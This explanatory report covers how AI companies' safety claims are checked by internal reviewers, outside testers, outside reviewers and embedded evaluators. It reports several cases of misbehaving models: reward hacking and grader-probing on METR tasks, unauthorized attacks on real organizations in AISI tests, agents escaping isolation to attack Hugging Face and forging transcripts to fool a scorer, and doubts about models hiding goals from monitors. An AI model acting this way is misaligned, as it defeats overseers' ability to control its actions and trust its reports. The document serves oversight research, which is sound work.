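Internal review protects the public only if the company acts on what reviewers find. Suppose, as an invented example, that internal reviewers detect 90% of false safety claims, but the company corrects or withdraws only half of those. Internal review then stops 45% of false claims, while outside testers who detect only 50% but always publish what they find stop 50%. If one claim in five is false, and either check passes 95% of the true ones, then 12.6% of the claims that remain after internal review are false, compared with 11.6% after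 outside testing. If the company acted on 90% of its reviewers' findings, the internal figure would fall to 4.8%. Defenders of internal review are right that insiders could be the best checkers available, but that depends on whether the company acts on their objections, which outsiders rarely see.

Internal reviewers have reasons to overlook problems, because they work for the same company as the team they review and often have a financial interest in the release. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability," as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. OpenAI has since agreed to let evaluators from four outside organizations work in its labs. The company's directors have a different obligation from its staff. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California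 and Delaware required its directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). But the directors can weigh only the concerns that reach them, and that depends on the staff.

Candor does not help reviewers catch a mistake that everyone in the company shares, such as a token limit that all its testers think is high enough. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period before staff audit controls they recently helped design. This stops people from reviewing their own work, but they keep the company's habits when they change teams. Someone who had never worked there might set a higher limit and rerun the test.

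## Tests run by outside organizations

Governments, nonprofits and security companies test models that other organizations have built. Government testers include AISI in the UK and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US, which is part of the Commerce Department and was recently renamed CAISSI. Nongovernment testers include METR and Apollo Research, which looks for deception. Outside tests make up a minority of the published evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and classes 68% of them as internal.

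### Why companies bring in outsiders

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced models, gives three purposes for outside assessments.

Outside testers can check a company's own result, which is called confirmation. Suppose a company claims that its model failed to break into a network in ten attempts. Testers might rerun those attempts with the same prompts and scoring. They usually rerun only results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A rerun can reveal a faulty scoring script, or a score that changes when somebody rewords the prompt, but it can't reveal that the token limit was too low if it uses the same limit.

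Testing for robustness means checking whether the company's conclusion holds under a different method. The testers might build their own practice network and allow 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 10 million. According to OpenAI, raising the token limit this way improved performance by up to 59% on AISI's simulated networks, and scores were still rising at the higher limit.

The third purpose is to add to the company's expertise or staff. A company may have nobody who can judge whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, and some of the relevant knowledge is classified. In such cases, outsiders design a test the company couldn't design alone, and there may be no published claim for them to check.

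The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near one might benefit from robustness tests too. But the company's own tests usually determine how far away the model appears to be. If those tests underestimate the model, the company will commission the kind of check least likely to reveal the mistake.

### From agreement to publication

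OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms that outside testers agree to before a test. Testers sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the contract treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including the testers' own results from them. OpenAI offers all its testers payment or free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result.

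Agreements with governments are voluntary too. CAISI signed its first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The newer agreements, from May 2026, let CAISI test models before and after release.

The developer then supplies a model, which may not be the one it will release. OpenAI gave GPT-5's outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved during development) and the final launch candidates, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Testing an early checkpoint leaves more time to fix problems, but further training can change what the model does.

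The two sides must also decide whether the safeguards stay on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) found that outsiders mostly tested models with safeguards in place. A hacking test of such a model may measure little more than how often it refuses. By November 2025, OpenAI reported that cybersecurity and biology testers had used models both with and without safeguards. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow developers to supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The invented claim needs both kinds of test because it covers both ability and refusals.

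Outside testers often have little time. Charnock and colleagues list this, along with limited access and information, among the factors that make outside tests less rigorous. Suppose a tester has ten working days, spends three getting the model to work with the tester's software, and needs two at the end to read transcripts and write up the result. In the remaining five days, the tester can run hundreds of attempts in parallel, but if each round takes a day to run and a day to study, the tester can complete only two rounds. A company's own staff might have spent months finding out which tools and prompts suit the model.

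Outside testers also write their own tasks. AISI has 95 "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a practice system to find hidden data. It built the advanced ones with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the practitioner tasks and 71.4% of the expert ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The practitioner tasks can no longer show whether a newer model is better, so AISI has to keep writing harder ones.

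Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove the tested ability or block the model's release. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 still answered every question correctly on two versions of one test and scored 99.6% on another. However, Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. A model that suspects its honesty is being tested may behave honestly for that reason, so the scores are weaker evidence than they seem of how it would behave without that suspicion.

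The developer usually comments on a draft before publication. This can improve the report, since a tester may have misconfigured the model or left out a tool that customers have. It can also give the developer power over the findings, as in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI had a contractual right to block some conclusions. The Future of Life Institute reports that testers of GPT-5 could publish without approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model.

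Some results never reach the public. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why the center's reports on the safety of particular systems had stopped. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. Its tests may still inform officials and help developers fix problems. But customers who can't see the results gain no assurance from them, and may not know which models the center tested.

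### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much an outside result can depend on a decision about scoring. METR lists what OpenAI supplied:

- the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, both through an API (a connection that lets software send requests to the model)
- access to the model's raw chain of thought
- a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software
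- updated answers to key parts of a questionnaire about risk

METR then tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, on a suite of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard harness. METR counts reward hacking and using strategies the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the tests that would grade its work.

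METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| How METR treated attempts with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | Over 270 hours | METR considers the estimate far beyond the reliable range of its tasks |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

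The estimates differ so much because of how METR gets from scores to a horizon. It fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a skilled human would need. A simple version is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, a sets the chance on one-hour tasks, and b sets how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) hours.

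In an invented example, a is 3 and the model succeeds on about 95% of one-hour tasks. If it also succeeds on 40% of 16-hour tasks, b is 0.85 and the horizon is about 11.5 hours. At 73% success on the 16-hour tasks, b is 0.5 and the horizon is 64 hours. At 82%, b is 0.37 and the horizon is about 276 hours. The increase from 73% to 82% more than quadruples the estimate. If a suite has few long tasks, a decision about a handful of disputed attempts could produce a change that size.

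Each scoring method also depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which will be wrong for some of them. Counting them as successes gives it credit for software work it did not do. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most.

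METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The model's scores on other benchmarks, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI abilities both suggested that it was not far ahead of other models on software and research tasks. METR's judgment is sensible, but this is much weaker evidence than a successful test would have been. Because METR relied partly on OpenAI's benchmark scores, treating those scores and METR's conclusion as independent sources partly counts the same evidence twice. The trend is also a poor guide to whether a model departs from it, which is the case an outside test most needs to catch.

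METR also drew some reassurance from the misbehavior. Its staff saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told them about internal incidents that included attempts to conceal misbehavior. Because OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, METR thought it would probably catch more serious tendencies too, such as systematic power-seeking. The argument is weakest for a model that hides its behavior well, since catching clumsy deception is little evidence of how often skillful deception goes undetected. METR acknowledges a version of this problem, saying it might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional test before release can't settle whether such models behave better or just hide their misbehavior better.

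### Rivals as testers

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than the Claude models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to cooperate with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

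A rival has the staff and computing power that many testers lack, and a commercial reason to look for faults, so Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly credible. But two companies that test each other can hurt each other, which gives both a reason to be gentle. Each company also used tests it had developed on its own models, so some differences in score may reflect the maker's familiarity with the test. Customers were already using all six models, so the results came too late to affect a release decision.

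### When outside tests reach real systems

Removing safeguards makes a test of a model's abilities more informative, but it also gives testers a more dangerous system to contain. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. AISI had turned off the developers' misuse filters and allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, models took unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a model used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

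That month a similar problem came to light at Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular meant to cut its exercises off from the internet but misconfigured them. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise.

Nine of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, included unauthorized actions, but AISI says that it can't yet estimate how likely such behavior is in other conditions. The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them, so a single early decision may have affected several runs. Some prompts also wrongly led the model to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope.

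AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is adding monitoring that can block actions during a test. In October, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for developers and testers, including strict lists of permitted network connections, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). These precautions could make a model seem less capable than it is by preventing it from looking up a new software flaw or downloading a tool mid-test, as a real attacker could. Testers can partly make up for this by supplying tools in advance, but they have to guess which ones the model would have used.

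### Do the findings change anything?

Outside testers sometimes find flaws in AI systems. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are filters meant to stop people from tricking a model into giving prohibited answers. AISI and CAISI tested several versions of them before release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. The testers found ways around the filters, including disguised requests and attacks that worked across many topics. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that Anthropic changed the filters' design as a result. CAISI also found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Both developers were working with the testers and chose to publicize what they learned.

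The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for such responses in the public record. Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then sorted the findings.

| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about advanced models | 1,120 |
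| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings without a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86.0%) |

The researchers counted a company as having responded only if it publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings received such a response. The researchers found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

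The 86% figure may include serious findings that companies acted on. The study counted a company as not responding if it fixed a flaw without crediting the testers. Companies can have good reasons to keep a fix quiet, such as withholding useful details from attackers. They may also have replaced the model or fixed the problem as part of a larger update. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings counted as having no response, they would have acted on 102 of the 179, or 57%. The public record is consistent with almost any share from 14% up.

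The sample may also lean toward findings that companies had less opportunity to act on. Testers who work with a developer before release can report a problem privately, and if the developer fixes it before anyone publishes a report, the finding might never enter the study. When academics test a released model on their own, the developer may not learn of a problem until the public does.

Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who relies on outside tests to make models safer. A company that wanted credit for fixing a problem could usually say so without revealing how it fixed it. The researchers conclude that there is limited public evidence that developers respond consistently, and they recommend formal rules for responses and follow-up like those in the drug, energy and transport industries. That recommendation is reasonable even if most companies are fixing problems quietly, because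 outsiders currently can't tell those companies from the ones that do nothing.

Publishing a finding can correct a false claim even if the company does nothing, so that a customer who reads it knows not to rely on the model's refusals. But attackers can read it too, and the weakness remains until somebody fixes it.

### What outside tests can answer

Outside tests bear mostly on the second of the five questions that a check must answer, whether the test would have shown the danger if it were there. New tasks, a larger budget and testers with different habits all make it less likely that a dangerous ability will go unnoticed. How much they help depends on how different the outside test is from the developer's own. OpenAI now asks outside testers of its models to run at least a baseline with Codex and gives them advice on drawing out the models' full abilities. This should prevent weak results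 from testers who don't know the model well, but testers who follow only the developer's advice may share the developer's blind spots.

Outside tests provide less direct evidence on the other questions. Testers can tell whether the company produced its figure as described only if they rerun its test or see its records. METR's tasks, for example, could not reveal a mistake in OpenAI's own logs. The developer may also supply a version that differs from the one in use, sometimes deliberately, as when its safeguards are removed. Even a test of the version in use may not predict its behavior in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results provide much information beyond the settings of the test.

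Testers also can't easily tell whether the company left anything out, because they usually see only the models it gives them. Deciding whether the conclusion follows requires judging the company's whole argument, including its threshold and its assumptions about attackers. METR gave an opinion on part of that question for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had to rely on OpenAI's benchmark scores as well as its own judgment. For the invented claim, even if the model failed again with ten times the tokens, we still wouldn't know how much it helps a human hacker.

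## Outside review of a company's own evidence

An outside reviewer reads a company's argument and evidence, then judges whether the conclusion follows. For the invented claim that a model could not break into a network without human help, a reviewer would ask for the logs of the company's ten attempts, the results from the three practice networks it left out, and the reasons for treating a success rate below 20% as safe. An outside tester would instead build a new practice network and see how far the model got.

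A reviewer could learn from the logs that four of the ten attempts crashed, which a new test would not reveal. A reviewer can also object that the claim leaves out how much the model helps a human hacker, even if every figure is correct. But a reviewer who runs no tests may not notice that 10 million tokens was too few. Reviewers therefore do better if they already know from other work what the model can do.

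### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Anthropic wrote its first report on sabotage risk in 2025. It defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model will act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might corrupt its successors' training data. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for obligations that the company's scaling policy might later impose. Anthropic (2025) had already decided that Claude Opus 4 was not capable enough to trigger those obligations, so no decision under the policy depended on the report.

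METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accompanied that report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that a model could take over scientific research.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | Non-public material the reviewers saw | Verdict on the conclusion | Verdict on the support for it |
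|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Risk very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, internal review, sample data from alignment tests, answers to a checklist, one staff interview | Agree | Strong enough, with three significant issues |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Risk very low but not negligible | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Agree | Several supporting claims weak |
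| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Risk very low | Survey questions, an internal review, some results from monitoring the pace of research | Agree | Inadequate |

METR's reviewers agreed with Anthropic all three times, but their opinion of its evidence got worse.

#### A checklist and a corrected answer

For the 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions it expected its assessment to rest on. Two of these were that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability, and that it knew of no ability the reviewers couldn't reach with the access they had. More broadly, METR asked Anthropic to confirm that it was not holding back anything else researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

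A checklist makes it riskier for a company to hide a problem, because the company has to make a false statement instead of just leaving the problem out. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

One of the answers was wrong. Anthropic first said that it had put negligible training pressure on the model's chain of thought. Staff and automated monitors read the chain of thought for signs of bad intentions, and a model penalized in training for writing such things may learn to stop writing them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An outside test probably would not have found this, because the evidence was in Anthropic's training records. But METR could not search those records itself, and depended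 on Anthropic to look again and report what it found.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact other staff. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence. If one in ten of the relevant staff knew of a problem, one randomly chosen interview would have a 10% chance of reaching someone who knew. Ten interviews would have a 65% chance, and it would take 29 to reach 95%. Volunteers are also not a random sample, and worried employees might be more or less likely than others to come forward.

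Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than earlier models relied partly on its estimates of the increase in effective computing power used for training. METR received details of the method but could not directly verify the estimates.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about whether Opus 4 could reliably hide its intentions during complex tasks. Anthropic argued that it could not, because it would have to work out any effective strategy for doing so without written reasoning. METR replied that hiding a motive may not be a complex task, since training could make it a habit that needs no written plan. METR was therefore less confident that Anthropic's alignment tests would have exposed a misaligned model. It still considered significant sabotage unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

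Anthropic revised its report several times in response to the review. METR raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of its review, and three significant issues and nine minor ones in the published version.

#### Errors the reviewers learned about in private

METR's March 2026 review drew on private correspondence about SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting a monitor's attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models, but then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to deceive, but slightly more inclined to expect mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

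Anthropic had also used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that people had done a basic check of those and found them no more worrying than the rest. METR downgraded its concern from significant to minor. Someone who saw only the scan's headline result would not have known about the missed tasks or the check.

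METR's own tests also contributed to its doubts about Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's alignment assessment. The reviewers rated their agreement with that claim "uncertain" because they thought the model could probably recognize many of the test scenarios as artificial, and because they knew of misbehavior the assessment had missed. For example, while estimating time horizons for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. It cautions that its infrastructure and its methods for detecting cheating differed between the two models.

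#### A survey of 16 people

Models already score near the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy, so its February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on a staff survey to show that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The survey asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

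METR obtained the questions from Anthropic's employee survey. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)," so an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would have ticked the same box. The introduction told employees that the survey was one of Anthropic's main inputs on "ruling out or in" a higher level of danger. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see."

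Five of the 16 had at first given a more worrying answer. Three thought it likely that the model could soon do the job, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. METR (2026) found that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted this person as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

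METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, though it received only summaries of the conversations. But following up only on worrying answers can skew the result even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of the 16 believe the model meets the threshold and the other 12 don't, and a quarter of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people will then say yes, three of them by mistake. Talking to those six will correct the three mistakes but miss the believer who mistakenly said no, so the final count will be three believers instead of four.

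METR also raised an objection that no survey could resolve. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research, but AI systems could speed up research enormously by writing all the code and running all the experiments while people still chose the overall direction.

METR says it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own evaluations, and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of science. That record of public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it didn't exist when Anthropic had to decide whether to release the model. Reviewers of the next model won't have such a record before its release, when their review would be most useful.

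### Reviews beyond sabotage and AI research

METR did not review the Risk Report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic report and is now reviewing the August 2026 report's chapter on those weapons, according to NDTV. The new review could fill a gap, since Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of those risks when it released Claude Mythos 5.1.

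When SecureBio runs its own tests, it keeps some tasks entirely private, compares scores on those with scores on the others, and gives developers only summary statistics, so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks. It has no such protection when it reviews a chapter based on a company's own tests, because the company has all the tasks and answers.

Review can be the only practical outside check when repeating the work would cost too much. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download and train further. To find out how dangerous someone could make them, OpenAI trained the larger one to do as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks. It asked outside experts to review the method and adopted some, but not all, of their recommendations. Few outsiders could have repeated the training. The experts could judge whether the method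 was likely to bring out dangerous abilities, but their review did not confirm OpenAI's scores.

In all these cases the company chose the argument and the reviewer responded to it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead chose the question, which was how much danger AI agents pose inside the companies that develop them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chains of thought and examine non-public evidence. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the public version.

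80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* summarizes the overall finding that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments," in which agents pursue their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. This finding is compatible with Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe was very low, since a small rogue deployment could do little harm. But a company might not have published the finding in a report on its own models.

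The pilot included a questionnaire for the companies, and METR used it again when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. Asking every company the same questions lets reviewers see what has changed since the last model, and makes it easier to notice when one company avoids a question that others have answered.

### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research work at its offices for a total of six days to find out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found.

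The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken that way. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

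The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer. To prove success, an agent had to submit a secret code called a flag. Within hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated the flags and could have submitted correct ones, but they held back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not obtained its flag in the intended way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents also developed a way to fake their transcripts, so that a transcript would show one command when the agent had run another.

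The investigators used four main sources.

| Source | What it provided | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | 1.2 million entries, which made up the 70,000 messages and files | Agents also communicated in other places |
| Agent transcripts | About 1,300, with the full chain of thought | Most lacked some activity, and about 7% contained faked results |
| OpenAI researchers | Conversations with nine of them | OpenAI's own investigation was still under way |
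| Analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol | More than a thousand pages | The model made errors, and copies of it had taken part in the attack |

#### Checking for missing transcripts

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These could show how the attack worked, but they were a poor guide to how many agents stayed out of it. The original plan was for two days at OpenAI, but after the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets, it invited them back twice. On the last visit it supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, whether or not they had attacked anything.

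The investigators then checked whether this larger set was complete. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because some transcripts had pieces missing, the data covered a little over 90% of that activity.

This is a good way to look for omissions because it checks one record against another, but it misses agents that never wrote on the board. The investigators saw signs of agents sharing files elsewhere. Their scans of the transcripts suggested that this was a small minority of the communication, but they had no separate record to test that against.

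#### What they could not check

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis and spot-checked what they could. They ran it on about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The model missed a large amount of data when making one early chart and invented differences between two datasets. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

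The investigators worried that GPT-5.6 Sol had given them too charitable a picture of how deceptive the agents were. This affects one of their more reassuring findings, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). That finding rests partly on a search of the transcripts, and a search biased in the agents' favor would miss some of the deception. Greenblatt published the account on Redwood's site, but it summarizes the same joint investigation, so it does not independently confirm the finding.

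METR lists several subjects outside the agreed scope:

- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of its plans to fix the problem
- the extent of the security breach
- how the behavior arose in training
- whether it was part of a broader pattern
- the accuracy of OpenAI's own report on the incident, which the investigators didn't see before publication

The investigation covered events only through July 13, but agents compromised OpenAI's own systems after that date. The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model, an unreleased one that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too. That was a sensible precaution, but it kept outsiders from testing whether the agents would have done something worse under different conditions.

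The Decoder reports that METR had argued for a wider inquiry, possibly lasting weeks or months, in which independent investigators would trace such behavior to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. METR also saw value in narrower initial investigations that quickly establish basic facts. The six days at OpenAI fit that description, and they produced much better evidence about what the agents did than about why OpenAI's training produced agents that would do it.

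### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to that of its staff. METR tried a version of this during its Frontier Risk Report by placing David Rein inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses that a model could exploit. According to 80,000 Hours, he found several.

Anthropic made a longer arrangement with METR in October 2026. NDTV reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic previously had a general right to veto METR's 2026 reviews, and METR had said it wanted to limit the company to redactions in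 future. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrowly scoped investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can make redactions, which evaluators can challenge in public |
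| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

The company may expand SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review of the August report. It is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on evaluations and adversarial testing, and is in talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Architecture could matter for safety because a model that does large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next could reason without leaving anything for a monitor to read. In its 2025 checklist, METR asked whether the model did this, but an evaluator who can't examine the architecture may have to rely on the company's answer. Without customer data, an evaluator can't read the conversations in which people tried to misuse a model, and has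 to judge the safeguards from tests and any summaries Anthropic provides.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in November, partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord on AI. Depending on the work, evaluators may receive versions of a model saved during training, source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems. They can also talk to the responsible engineers. ITPro describes what each organization will examine.

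| Organization | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two separate assessments that focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss, and how to improve them |
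| Goodfire | How models change during training, to help with debugging and alignment |

Transluce's work will be close to the reviews described above, since it starts from OpenAI's own evaluations. METR will examine a model while OpenAI is still training it, when changing course is easier than after a release. Goodfire will also publish what it discovers, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so its work sounds more like technical help than a check on OpenAI's claims.

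Embedding has produced few results to judge it by so far. OpenAI's evaluators had not yet reported when ITPro described the agreements, and METR had promised that its report on Anthropic would describe the limits of its access. Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee that this will continue. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company promises only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive, public outside review of its Risk Reports.

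### Problems that never reach the reviewer

Outside reviewers have shown that they can find faults in reasoning, but it is harder to tell how often missing evidence causes them to overlook a problem. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for some traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious thing in the report. A reviewer could have confirmed everything the company wrote about how well the filters worked and still not have known that 133 million conversations bypassed them. To catch this, the reviewer would have needed a list of every way to reach the models and a way to check that the list was complete.

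In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 hypothetical safety claims are false. Suppose 120 are false because of a mistake visible in the documents a reviewer reads, and 80 because of something the documents omit. A reviewer who catches 80% of the visible mistakes and none of the omissions will pass 104 false claims. If 95% of the true claims also pass, 12.0% of the passed claims will be false. Catching every visible mistake but no omissions would lower that to 9.5%. Catching 80% of the visible mistakes and half of the omissions would lower it to 7.8%.

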